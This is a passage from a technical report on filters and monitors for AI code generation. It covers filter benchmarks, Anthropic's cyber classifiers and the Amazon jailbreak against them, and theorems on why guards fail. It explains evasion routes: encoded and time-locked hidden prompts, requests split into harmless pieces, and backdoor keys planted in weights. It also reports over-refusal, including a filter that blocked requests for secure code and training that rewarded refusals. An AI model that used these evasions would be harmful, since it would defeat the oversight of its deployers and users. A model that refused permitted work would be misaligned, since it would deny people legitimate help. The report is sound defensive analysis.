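| Enkrypt AI | 0.904 | 0.920 | 0.05 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 0.922 | 0.938 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o with detailed instructions | 0.972 | 0.962 | 1.5 |
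| GPT-4o told to reason step by step | 0.964 | 0.956 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet told to reason step by step | 0.986 | 0.857 | 8.6 |

Azure's perfect score on PHTest is weak evidence that it filters well, because a filter that never blocks anything would get the same score. Claude had the best score on the attacks but the worst on the harmless prompts. If every PHTest prompt counts as harmless, its F1 of 0.857 means it wrongly blocked 25% of them.

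A filter can also do well on one set of harmless prompts and very badly on another. Bedrock scored only 0.112 on a public collection of popular ChatGPT prompts, which by the same calculation means it blocked about 94% of them. This may be because many of these prompts tell the model to play a role, as some attacks do.

A deployer can't avoid the trade-off when moving the threshold of a single filter, but can sometimes avoid it by choosing a different filter. GPT-4o with detailed instructions scored higher on both sets than GPT-4o told to reason step by step, and took less than a third of the time. However, none of the tested filters was best at everything.

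Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the filters they tested. On their own set of attacks hidden in long prompts, that filter got a perfect score, while GPT-4o with detailed instructions scored 0.541. Long prompts are still worth testing, since some filters read only a limited amount of text and coding agents often work with whole files. The models are now old and most of the prompts had nothing to do with code, so the exact scores are a poor guide for a coding product today.

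### Anthropic's filters against cyber misuse

Anthropic uses classifiers to check every user request to Fable 5. If they detect offensive security work, such as writing malware or exploits, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is notified. A false positive therefore lowers the quality of the answer, but the user usually still gets one.

#### Misses

According to Anthropic's launch announcement, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tasks, though nobody tried to evade them in that test. An outside partner then tested the model with harmful single requests. It complied with none, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are ways of wording prompts to get around a model's safeguards. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different requests, and found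 none, though AISI made some progress towards one in a short test.

Amazon researchers found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, provide an exploit, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models worldwide until 1 July. Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak exposed no ability unique to its strongest models. Adaptive testing can find weaknesses in a filter that a fixed set of tests misses.

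Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure applies only to that known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block new ones.

#### False positives

At launch, Anthropic said that the filters triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes correct blocks and counts sessions rather than requests, so it is not a false positive rate. It is also an average over all users, most of whom probably never do security work. On its help page, Anthropic tells people who do routine cybersecurity tasks to expect high fallback rates.

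Security researchers complained soon after the launch. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM wrote that the model rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post", according to SC Media. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, said that asking for secure code set off the filters. That error would be particularly unfortunate if it was common, because asking for secure code is one of the easiest ways to get it. These individual reports can't show how often such errors happened.

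The filters also hindered independent testing. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%, so testers who didn't notice would have recorded Opus 4.8's score as Fable 5's.

#### Later changes

Anthropic has since loosened the filters. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users would get roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. One company founder told Axios that his users had wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. In November, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that early tests of Fable 5.2 showed about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks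 than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones.

A developer can reduce false positives without missing more attacks by retraining the classifier, as Anthropic did with its biology filter. Anthropic rewrote the description of what the filter should allow and forbid, listing harmless uses in detail, and asked experts to comment. It then created new training data from the description, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful requests. Retraining this way makes the filter better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, whereas moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

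Filters now also affect which models reach the public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. Anthropic, which Amodei runs, has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The pause suggests the company doesn't consider its current filters good enough for more capable models.

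### Combining filters

Since every filter misses something, deployers often use several. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful items, and either can block an item. If their errors are independent, the share that gets past both is:

0.10 × 0.10 = 1%

If both filters fail on the same items, the second adds nothing and the combined miss rate is still 10%. For anything in between, let m be the miss rate of each filter and ρ the correlation between their misses:

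combined miss rate = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

With m = 0.10 and a correlation of only 0.3, the combined miss rate is 3.7%, nearly four times the figure for independent errors.

Filters often fail on the same items. Two classifiers may have learned from similar examples, and two scanners may lack a rule for the same flaw. Guo and colleagues had three models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, vote on whether code was insecure. The vote scored 0.74. After the models reviewed each other's judgements, it scored 0.75, the same as Claude alone. Giving GPT-4o the results of code scanners lowered its score from 0.64 to 0.61.

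Filters that read different things are more likely to make different mistakes. According to *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI*, 17.6% of attacks on agents in the AgentDojo tests succeeded without filters, 2.9% with AlignmentCheck alone and 1.75% with the whole LlamaFirewall package. The other scanners stopped about 40% of the attacks that would have got past AlignmentCheck, a useful gain given that they need much less compute.

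Extra filters also add false positives. If each of two filters wrongly blocks 1% of harmless items, together they block up to 2%. A deployer can require both filters to agree before blocking, which reduces false positives but lets more harmful items through. If each filter misses 10% of harmful items and their errors are independent, the combined filter would miss 19%.

Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code works in this second way, because its slower stage can reverse a block by the first. A deployer can measure how much its filters overlap by running them on the same labelled examples and counting the harmful ones that get past both.

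## What filters cannot do in principle

Retraining has made some filters more accurate, but for some rules about what programs may do, short proofs show that no amount of work could remove every error. These proofs rest on assumptions that real filters only partly meet, and they don't show how often a filter will fail in use.

### Predicting what a program will do

Suppose a filter has to block any program that deletes the shop's order database, and a coding agent writes this:

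```python
n = 3
while sum_of_smaller_divisors(n) != n:
    n = n + 2
delete("orders.db")
```

The program searches the odd numbers for one that equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as the even number 6 does (1 + 2 + 3). If it finds one, it deletes the database; otherwise it runs forever and does no harm. To classify these four lines correctly, the filter would have to determine whether such a number exists, a question mathematicians have studied for centuries.

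Running the program first may not show whether it is harmful. If it deletes a test copy of the database, the run shows that it is harmful, but if it has deleted nothing after a year, it might still delete the database the next day.

A proof could settle whether this one search ever finishes, and the filter could store the answer. But an attacker could use a different search, so the filter needs a method that works for every search. A yes-or-no question about texts is decidable if some algorithm always finishes and gives the right answer for every text. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish, so that question is undecidable.

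The deletion question is therefore undecidable too. If we take any program that deletes nothing and add a last line that deletes the database, the new program deletes the database exactly when the original finishes. So a perfect deletion filter would also determine whether any given program finishes, which Turing showed no algorithm can do.

A second, more direct argument uses a program that contains a copy of the filter, runs it on the program's own text, and deletes the database only if the verdict is "harmless". Either verdict is therefore wrong. In 1987 Fred Cohen used a similar argument to show that no algorithm can decide whether a program is a virus.

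Rice's theorem (1953) shows more generally that any question that depends only on what a program does is undecidable if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. Questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "delete", can still be easy.

### When a perfect filter exists

In November 2026, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, worked out what these results mean for filters on AI output. They use the following definitions:

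- A policy is a set B of forbidden outputs.
- A guard is an algorithm that reads a prompt and an output, always finishes, and either blocks the output or passes it.
- A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, so it has no false negatives.
- A guard is permissive if it passes every permitted output, so it has no false positives.
- A guard is exact if it is both sound and permissive.

Either property is trivial to achieve by itself. A guard that blocks everything is sound, and one that passes everything is permissive.

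Their Theorem 1 assumes that the model could produce any finite text, given the right prompt and random choices. Under this assumption, an exact guard exists if and only if B is decidable.

One half of the proof is immediate: if an algorithm can decide whether a text is in B, the guard can run that algorithm. For the other half, suppose that someone has an exact guard. They can then find out whether any text w is forbidden:

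1. Go through all combinations of prompt and random choices in a fixed order until the model produces w. The search always ends, because the model can produce every text.
2. Give the guard that prompt together with w.
3. Read off the verdict, which must be correct because the guard is exact.

These steps decide B, so if B is undecidable, no exact guard can exist. The first step is necessary because an exact guard only has to be right about outputs the model could produce for the given prompt.

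The second part of the theorem is that if B is undecidable, every guard is wrong about infinitely many outputs. If a guard were wrong about only finitely many, its makers could make it exact by adding a list of exceptions. A sound guard's only errors are false positives, so it must block infinitely many permitted outputs, and a permissive guard must similarly pass infinitely many forbidden ones.

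This limit applies to any guard, however it is built, including a language model. It also applies to guards that make random choices, since for any such guard there is some output that it gets wrong at least half the time.

#### Programs judged by their behaviour

Rice's original theorem is about what a program returns when it finishes. A program can delete a database without ever returning anything, so Amer and colleagues restate the theorem for the sequence of actions a program performs. No exact guard exists for a policy against programs that perform some harmful action, whether the policy covers one particular input or all possible inputs.

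The version for all inputs seems to cover vulnerable code, although Amer and colleagues don't discuss that case. A rule such as "no visitor can make this program fetch another customer's order" depends on what the program would do on every possible input, so no guard can enforce it exactly.

A deployer can instead enforce a stricter rule about the text, for example that every database command must be a parameterised query with fixed wording. This is easy to check, but it blocks some safe programs, such as one that lets visitors sort the results and takes the column name from an approved list. Programmers can write rules with fewer false positives, but no rule can eliminate false positives without letting some flawed programs through.

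| Rule | Can a guard enforce it exactly? |
|---|---|
| No output contains a phrase from a fixed list | Yes, by searching the text |
| On a given input, no program deletes the database within its first million steps | Yes, by running a million steps in isolation |
| No program ever deletes the database | No, by Rice's theorem |
| No false statement of arithmetic gets through, and every true one does | No, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem |
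| No message leads its recipient to do harm | No, if the recipient carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory |

No person is like the recipient in the last row, and Amer and colleagues stress that they have not proved a theorem about persuasion.

### Why a monitor can succeed where a guard fails

A monitor can handle the deletion program perfectly without predicting what the program will do. It lets the search run and checks each action just before the program performs it. The program tries to delete the database only if the search ends, and the monitor stops it at that point.

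Formally, a monitor's policy is a set of forbidden sequences of actions. Every continuation of a forbidden sequence is also forbidden, because later good behaviour doesn't undo a violation. Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide whether a sequence is forbidden. When the policy is a list of harmful actions, this is easy because the monitor only has to check whether the next action is on the list. It then prevents every listed action and stops a program only when the program is about to perform one.

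This guarantee has three conditions. Someone must list the harmful actions in advance, and the monitor must see every action and be able to stop each one in time. Real systems often fail to meet all three. A program can destroy a database by overwriting it as well as by deleting it, so a list that mentions only deletion is incomplete. In the sandbox escapes that Pillar Security published, trusted programs did the damage from outside the sandbox, where the agent's limits no longer applied.

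Claude Code's auto mode is also a monitor, but its classifier has to decide whether the user authorised an action. No fixed list of actions can capture that, so the theorem gives no assurance about auto mode's decisions. The theorem does apply to a rule that the agent may never delete a particular database, provided the rule covers every way of deleting it.

#### When the harm is in the text

A monitor loses its advantage if the violation is delivering a forbidden text. Suppose B is an undecidable set of texts, and the policy forbids delivering any of them. The sequence "write w, then deliver it" is forbidden exactly when w is in B. A monitor that always judged such sequences correctly would therefore decide B, which is impossible.

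Vulnerable code in a repository seems to be a case of this kind, though this is an inference from the theorem, not an example from Amer and colleagues. Saving the shop's search page to the shared repository is an ordinary action, and whether it does harm depends on how the page will behave when visitors use it. A monitor watching the agent would have to read the page and predict that behavior, just as a guard would.

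The shop can still place a second monitor where the page runs. Amer and colleagues note that if the violation is a later action by whoever receives the text, a monitor that observes this action can be exact. The restricted database account described earlier works this way. But only a deployer who controls the running program can use such a monitor. A company that ships software usually can't watch what happens on its customers' machines, and a deployer that refuses requests for password stealers can't monitor the criminal's computer. For both, checking the code before handing it over is more important.

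### Filters that are much faster than the model

Theorem 1 does not account for speed, but real filters have to be fast and use little compute. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that, for some models, no filter with much less computing time than the model it protects can screen out every harmful prompt without also blocking ordinary ones.

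#### The assumption

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a locked message that someone can make quickly but that takes a known, large amount of computation to open. Using many computers at once doesn't speed this up much. The best-known puzzle, from 1996, asks for the value of

r^(2^t) mod n

Solving the puzzle means starting with r and squaring it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut, so the person who makes the puzzle gets the answer almost at once. Everyone else apparently has to do the squarings one after another. Nobody has proved that there is no faster way, but decades of work in cryptography support the assumption.

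#### The logic of the proof

The argument has five steps:

1. An attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to open and the filter doesn't.
2. With some adjustments, the locked puzzle looks like a string of random numbers to anyone who can't open it.
3. A program that writes ordinary prompts makes random choices as it goes. The attacker uses the puzzle in place of those choices, and the result reads like any other prompt.
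4. Ball and colleagues construct a model that can work out the choices behind a prompt, open the puzzle and answer the hidden request.
5. A fast filter that could pick out these prompts would be able to distinguish the puzzle from random numbers without opening it, which contradicts the assumption.

The filter must therefore treat both kinds of prompt alike. Since it has to pass nearly all ordinary prompts, it will pass nearly all of the attacker's too. Rewriting prompts instead of blocking them may not help either. Ball and colleagues extend the result to filters that make limited edits, provided the hidden message can survive those edits.

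The proof works only if the filter is far faster than the model. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) define the gap by giving the model t steps and the filter t^ε, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.5 and the model took 10¹² steps, the result would cover filters limited to a million steps, but not a filter that took a tenth as many steps as the model.

If the model and the attacker share a secret key, the result holds even for filters that are slower than the model, as long as the filters can't break standard cryptography. Most deployers don't need to worry about a model that cooperates with attackers, but a deployer that downloads weights from a source it doesn't trust can't be sure that nobody has planted such a key in them.

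#### Output filters

Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on output filters. For any harmless model, they construct a second model and a measure of harm that counts the second model's outputs as harmful, but no efficient filter can distinguish these outputs from the harmless model's. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The harm comes from a message locked inside the output, which takes far longer to open than the filter can run.

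The researchers chose the measure of harm to suit the proof. They acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build when harmful outputs are easy to recognise. The result therefore shows that some kinds of harm could escape every practical output filter, but it doesn't show that malware or SQL injection is among them. For code, the closest match is a program like the one that searches for an odd number, which does damage only after a very long computation. A monitor could still stop that damage when the program attempted it.

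#### Experiments with real filters

In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, the conference version of the same work, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) added small experiments on two older filters, Llama Guard 2 and ShieldGemma. They rewrote 1,097 known jailbreak prompts in simple codes that a larger model might be able to decode. The share that got past Llama Guard 2 rose from 34% to between 66% and 88%, depending on the code. ShieldGemma let through 79% of the original prompts and between 78% and 92% of the coded ones.

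This confirms that small filters can miss requests in simple codes, but it does not test the theorem. A developer could train a filter to reject visibly encoded prompts, but the theorem's hidden prompts look exactly like ordinary ones. Nobody has shown that an existing model would decode them.

### Encoded answers and harmless parts

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) used Rice's theorem to argue that no filter can reliably judge programs by their meaning. They recognised that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real models, which have limits on length and memory, so they gave a separate argument for outputs of limited length.

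Suppose a user can instruct the model to encode its answers, and an encoded version of a forbidden text counts as forbidden whenever the user can decode it. For any forbidden text and any permitted one, some code turns the forbidden text into the permitted one. A filter with no information about which codes the user can decode therefore can't rule out that any given output is an encoded forbidden text. To be consistent, it would have to permit or forbid every output.

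This standard is very demanding. Anyone with a code that turns one particular forbidden text into one particular harmless text more or less has the forbidden text already, so they would learn little from the model. Glukhov and colleagues concede that attackers usually don't know which outputs a filter permits and would need a general-purpose code. Text in such a code often looks odd, so a filter can block it, but Ball and colleagues' construction shows that hidden text can look ordinary.

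Their other argument is more relevant to code-generation models. A user can ask for harmless pieces in separate conversations and combine them into something harmful, such as ransomware, whose separate functions can each be harmless. A filter that examines one exchange at a time may correctly pass every piece and never examine the finished program. Greater accuracy doesn't solve this, because each decision is already correct.

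An attacker who requests forbidden output in pieces has to know what to ask for and how to put the pieces together, as Glukhov and colleagues point out. For example, a filter that permits single letters permits the components of every forbidden text, but anyone who could arrange the letters correctly wouldn't need the model. The risk is greatest when the pieces are hard to write and easy to join, or when an agent joins them.

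A filter that checked all of a user's conversations together would catch some of these attempts, but it would still miss requests spread over several accounts or providers. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem and should control which users and inputs can reach which tools and data. Giving vetted users access to unfiltered models and limiting what an agent can reach both fit this advice.

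### How far the theorems reach

#### Limits on length

Every real model stops at some maximum length, so it has only finitely many possible outputs. Any finite set of forbidden outputs is decidable, because an algorithm can look up each output in a list. Theorem 1 therefore doesn't apply, and an exact guard exists.

This has little practical use because nobody could write the list. The 95 printable characters on an English keyboard can form about 10¹⁹⁷⁸ texts of 1,000 characters. Amer and colleagues also prove that, for an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can produce a correct guard for every maximum length. But they caution that the theorem doesn't show that an exact guard for a particular system would need a lot of computing resources. For example, a system that can output only "yes" or "no" is easy to guard.

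#### Restricted programs and proofs

A deployer can also accept only programs that must finish within a number of steps that an algorithm can calculate from the program's text. A guard can then find out what a program does on a given input by running it. But the number of steps may be huge, and a program that is harmless on one input may be harmful on another. In practice, a deployer might test each program for a minute on a few hundred inputs, which is useful but can miss harmful behavior.

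Engineers have used formal verification to prove important properties of particular programs, including the core of an operating system. These proofs don't conflict with Rice's theorem, which rules out a method that works for all programs. A deployer could require the model to supply a proof with each program, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The guard would be sound for the property the proof covers, but it would block safe programs that came without a valid proof.

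#### Average errors and attackers

The theorems don't set a minimum error rate. A guard can be wrong about infinitely many outputs and still almost never be wrong in practice if those outputs almost never occur. Amer and colleagues show that, for any policy, any fixed pattern of use and any error rate above zero, some sound guard wrongly blocks permitted outputs less often than that rate. It passes the permitted outputs on a finite list of common ones and blocks everything else. They don't offer a way to build this guard, since someone would first have to classify every output on the list. The rate at which a real filter misses attacks therefore has to be measured.

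An average is also a poor guide when an attacker chooses the input. Amer and colleagues give a simple lower bound on the expected loss per use:

expected loss ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the share of uses that come from an attacker, σ is the chance that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ is the smallest loss such an output causes. If one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds 5% of the time and causes at least $10,000 of damage, the expected loss is at least 50 cents per use, or $500,000 over a million uses. This bound holds even if the guard classifies 99.99% of all outputs correctly. Red-teaming is the obvious way to estimate σ.

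Amer and colleagues therefore advise against requiring that a system "never" produce an output defined by its meaning or effect. A better requirement states a tolerated error rate, the kind of use it applies to, and the kind of attacker it assumes. A deployer could ask for the same details when buying a filter.

They also argue that blocking more is not necessarily safer, because a filter may withhold information that someone needs to prevent harm. They give no measured example, but a filter that blocks requests for secure code, as one researcher said Anthropic's did, would withhold this kind of information.

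#### Specially constructed models

Ball and colleagues prove that prompt filters fail for a model they constructed to have this weakness. In their conference paper, they call the model's behaviour "stylized" and say that existing evidence about real models does not match the construction. But they argue that a filter designed without access to a model's internals should work for every model, so one counterexample is enough. That is a fair answer to anyone who promises a universal filter, but the theorem does not rule out a filter that works well for the particular model a deployer uses.

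Their 2025 paper also argues that artificial-looking weaknesses have led to real attacks before. In 2016, for instance, a thief took more than $60 million through a flaw in programs on the Ethereum network that some had regarded as theoretical. This is a good reason to look for real versions of the weakness, but it is not evidence that current models have it.

The theorem proves only that no filter much faster than the model can come with a guarantee that covers every possible model. Popular accounts have claimed more. For example, Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) says that the results should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology.

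### Can judgement be separate from intelligence?

Ball and colleagues (2025) drew the broad conclusion that an aligned AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement. By this they mean that other programs cannot make a powerful but untrusted model safe by judging its inputs and outputs. They argue that a filter much weaker than the model will miss some harmful prompts. If the filter is as capable as the model, they see little reason to keep the untrusted model, and someone still has to make sure the filter itself is safe.

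Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed a "Scientist AI", a system that would explain the world without pursuing goals of its own and could check the actions of other AI systems. Ball and colleagues object that, according to their theorem on output filters, even a checker stronger than the system it checks could miss some harmful outputs.

Two papers accept the theorems and build on them. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) attributes many jailbreaks to the gap in computing power between filters and models. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates the output result in more general terms. It points out that the measure of harm depends only on the output, although the filter also reads the prompt. The result is therefore a poor model of dual-use code, whose harm depends on who has it.

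The theorems are sound under their assumptions, but the claim about intelligence and judgement goes well beyond what they prove. Judging is often easier than creating. A simple program can check a proof that took great ingenuity to find, and a monitor can stop a deletion without determining why the agent attempted it. An equally capable second model can also help, because it can be given different information. Auto mode's classifier, for example, doesn't read the web pages that might mislead the agent.

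In the later conference version, Ball and colleagues dropped the claim from the title and abstract and moved the discussion of it to an appendix. However, the new conclusion makes another strong claim, that the resources put into safety must at least match those put into capability. The theorem on prompts rules out only filters that are far weaker than the model, so it doesn't establish what level of resources is enough. The theorem on outputs applies even to filters with more computing time than the model, so equal resources wouldn't guarantee safety.

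A clear advantage of building the judgement into the model is that once the model has decoded a hidden request that a fast filter could not read, it can also assess that request. But it doesn't always do so. Ball and colleagues describe a later attack, by Fairoze and colleagues, that used encoded requests to get past safeguards trained into commercial models such as Gemini. Quanta Magazine describes the same attack as a way past external filters, so it is unclear which safeguard failed.

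Rice's theorem also limits what training can achieve. Amer and colleagues prove that a model that writes only safe programs must be unable to write infinitely many other safe programs. In principle, therefore, a developer who trains a model to be cautious must either accept some harmful programs or give up some harmless ones, just as a deployer who adds a filter must.

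## Filters compared with changes to the model

Training and filtering share some limits in principle, but training changes the model itself, while a filter only controls what happens to a prompt or an answer. The base model still writes flawed code as often as before and can still write malware, and nothing prevents this in a product that lacks the filter.

Suppose a model writes flawed code for 30% of requests like the one for a shop's search page, and a scanner blocks 80% of the flawed programs and none of the sound ones. Users then get:

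sound code: 70%

no code: 0.80 × 30% = 24%

flawed code: 30% − 24% = 6%

The scanner prevents most of the harm but doesn't increase the amount of sound code the model produces. If training reduced the flawed share to 10%, users would get sound code 90% of the time and, with the same scanner, flawed code only 2% of the time. A deployer can send blocked code back for repair, but whether the repair works depends on the model.

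When a request is malicious, the right result is no code, so a filter can do as well as a trained refusal. The effectiveness of either safeguard then depends mainly on whether the person asking can get around it or remove it.

### SVEN: steering a model without retraining it

*Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) described SVEN, an early way to make a model write more secure code without changing its weights. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states, which it uses to predict what comes next. SVEN places extra hidden states, called a prefix, before the prompt. One prefix steers the model towards secure code and another steers it towards vulnerable code. Each is about 0.1% of the size of the model.

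He and Vechev learned the prefixes from 803 pairs of programs, each pair showing the code before and after somebody fixed a security flaw. Only the lines that the fix changed matter for security, so the training treats them differently from the rest. It minimises this sum:

loss = L_LM + w_CT × L_CT + w_KL × L_KL

- L_LM falls when a prefix makes its own kind of code more likely in the changed lines.
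- L_CT falls when the opposite prefix makes that code less likely.
- L_KL falls when the model's predictions for the unchanged lines stay close to those it would make without a prefix.

The weights w_CT and w_KL set the balance between security and working code. He and Vechev found that raising w_CT too far made the model write much less working code, while raising w_KL too far weakened the prefixes' control over security.

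On a 2.7-billion-parameter model, the secure prefix raised the share of programs that passed a CodeQL security check from 59.1% to 92.3%, and the vulnerable prefix lowered it to 36.8%. He and Vechev call the use of the vulnerable prefix adversarial testing, though it measures how far someone can degrade a model rather than how the model responds to hostile prompts. The share of ordinary programming problems solved at the first attempt fell from 14.0% to 11.7% with the secure prefix and to 12.5% with the vulnerable one.

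The training covered nine types of flaw. The benefit was smaller on 13 other types, where the secure prefix raised the share of secure programs from 49.1% to 57.3%.

Evidence on how well SVEN works with new wording is also mixed. When He and Vechev reworded one SQL task in many ways, the secure prefix produced secure code every time. Tessa and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks. Reversing the security advice in the comments cut the share of secure code by 13 percentage points with the secure prefix and raised it by 11 with the vulnerable prefix, which suggests that unfamiliar wording weakens both. As with SafeCoder, far less of SVEN's output passed the group's unit tests (roughly 6%) than CodeQL classified as secure (66.3%).

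SVEN can be combined with an output filter, since SVEN acts while the model generates code and the filter acts afterwards. But a deployer needs access to the model's hidden states to use SVEN's prefix, which rules out most hosted models.

### PurpCode: learning rules, then practising them

In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) describe how their team, the winning defender in Amazon's contest, changed a model's weights by training it in two stages.

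In the rule-learning stage:

1. A model receives a request along with general safety guidelines and hints about the flaws that the request might lead to. For a request to load a settings file, a hint might recommend a loading function that can't run hidden commands.
2. The model writes eight answers, each with its reasoning.
3. Automatic checks discard the answers that are insecure, don't work or refuse something harmless.
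4. The researchers train the model on one of the remaining answers, without the hints, so that it learns to recall the relevant rules itself.

In the reinforcement-learning stage, the model practises on a much larger set of about 143,000 requests. More than half are meant to provoke vulnerable code. The rest are malicious requests, ordinary programming problems and basic security questions. The model answers each request several times, and automatic checks score the answers. For requests meant to provoke vulnerable code, the scores are:

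| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Code in which the scanner CodeGuru finds no flaw | 1 |
| A refusal without code | 0.8 |
| Code with a flaw | 0 |

Liu and colleagues lowered the reward for refusals because the model had learned to refuse, since a response with no code always counted as secure. They kept the reward above zero because a refusal is better than vulnerable code and some of the requests should be refused.

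The training method, called GRPO, compares each answer with the others to the same request:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The model then becomes more likely to give answers with a positive advantage. Suppose it produces one secure program, one refusal and two flawed programs. The average reward is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.456, so the secure program has an advantage of 1.21, the refusal 0.77 and each flawed program −0.99. Training therefore makes the refusal more likely as well as the secure program. It discourages refusals on such a request only once the average reward is above 0.8, by which point the model already writes secure code most of the time. This makes the ordinary programming problems and security questions important, because a refusal there receives no reward.

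#### Results

Liu and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters and, for controlled comparisons, one with 14 billion. These are results for the smaller model, in per cent:

| Test | Before training | After rule learning | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code, judged by CodeQL (CodeLMSec) | 39.6 | 54.7 | 98.4 |
| Secure code under attacks from Amazon's contest | 47.9 | 59.1 | 79.3 |
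| Working and secure code (CWEval, Python) | 48.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| Safe answers to requests for help with cyberattacks | 99.1 | 99.1 | 96.2 |
| Harmless coding requests answered with secure code (XSCode) | 83.9 | 84.7 | 97.3 |
| Ordinary programming problems solved (MBPP+) | 68.5 | 64.0 | 66.4 |

The large gains on vulnerable code shrink when the code also has to work. CodeGuru supplied the training rewards and also scored the contest attacks and XSCode, so the model may have partly learned what CodeGuru overlooks. CodeLMSec's result is stronger evidence because it uses a different scanner, but it doesn't check whether the programs work. CWEval does, and the score there rose by only four points. All the published CWEval scores for the 14-billion-parameter model and its rivals are multiples of four, which suggests a set of 25 tasks, and if so the gain amounts to one task.

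Training had little room to improve the models' responses to malicious requests. On 1,000 tasks, the smaller model's rate of safe answers fell from 99.1% to 96.2%, which means about 38 unsafe answers instead of nine. Chance in the choice of tasks would not easily explain that drop, although Liu and colleagues attribute it to randomness. A second training run might still have turned out differently, and the larger model improved slightly. The larger model gave safe answers to 98.2% of the malicious requests from Amazon's contest, but resisted only 87.8% of one set of attacks spread over several turns, compared with 95.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. Its reinforcement learning had used only single requests.

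PurpCode reduced overrefusal. The 14-billion-parameter model answered 90.1% of harmless requests that resembled cyberattacks before training with either method and 97.9% after PurpCode training, so it became more helpful to people doing legitimate security work. After training with SafeCoder, an older method, the same model answered only 26.3%.

### Successors in 2026

PurpCode needed tens of thousands of security prompts. In *SecPI*, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) used 1,327 ordinary programming tasks and spent less than $100 per model. They used a language model to pick out tasks whose solutions could contain a security flaw. A stronger model then solved each task under detailed instructions to list the possible flaws, draft the program and revise it. Wang and colleagues trained the target model on these solutions with the instructions removed, so it learned to do the same analysis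 unprompted.

On CWEval, SecPI raised the share of QwQ 32B's code that was both working and secure from 48.2% to 62.2%. PurpCode's larger model scored 30.9% on the same test. These scores are a poor comparison of the training methods, because QwQ was already a reasoning model and scored well above PurpCode's model before any security training. The 14-point gain over QwQ's starting score is better evidence of SecPI's effect.

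The gain was much smaller on BaxBench, which tests whole web applications. Across four models, the share of working programs that were secure rose by an average of 23.3 percentage points, but the share of all programs that both worked and were secure rose by only 2.3 points. This could be because few programs worked to begin with, or because training stopped some of them from working. After training, only 22.0% of QwQ's applications both worked and were secure.

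*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) replaces the scanner that grades answers with a model trained to detect flaws. It also reports an "effective safety rate", which gives less credit to secure code that fails functional tests. This is a sensible response to the problem with PurpCode's scores, but a learned detector can also miss some kinds of flaws.

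### What training misses

The flawed programs behind PurpCode's training requests covered 90 of the 943 types of weakness that MITRE listed at the time. Reasoning may carry over to other types better than SVEN's prefixes did. When Wang and colleagues trained QwQ only on injection flaws, it also wrote working, secure code 9.9% more often in tasks about memory safety. But training on general weaknesses can't teach a model that a particular shop lets customers see only their own orders, so the deployer has to supply that rule in the prompt or in a test.

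Training can also make a model less useful. After SecPI, the four models' scores on general programming problems changed by −6.8% to +2%. A security reminder in the prompt also lowered the scores of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, by 6.2% and 4.1%, but a deployer can remove the reminder when a task doesn't need it.

Refusal training can also affect how well a model helps people defend software. *Beyond Refusal* (2026) compares versions of the same model with and without trained refusals on legitimate vulnerability analysis. The version with refusals was better at several simple diagnostic tasks, especially when the request read like an ordinary code review. How much refusals hindered defenders depended on the context, so a security team can't assume that a model without them will work better.

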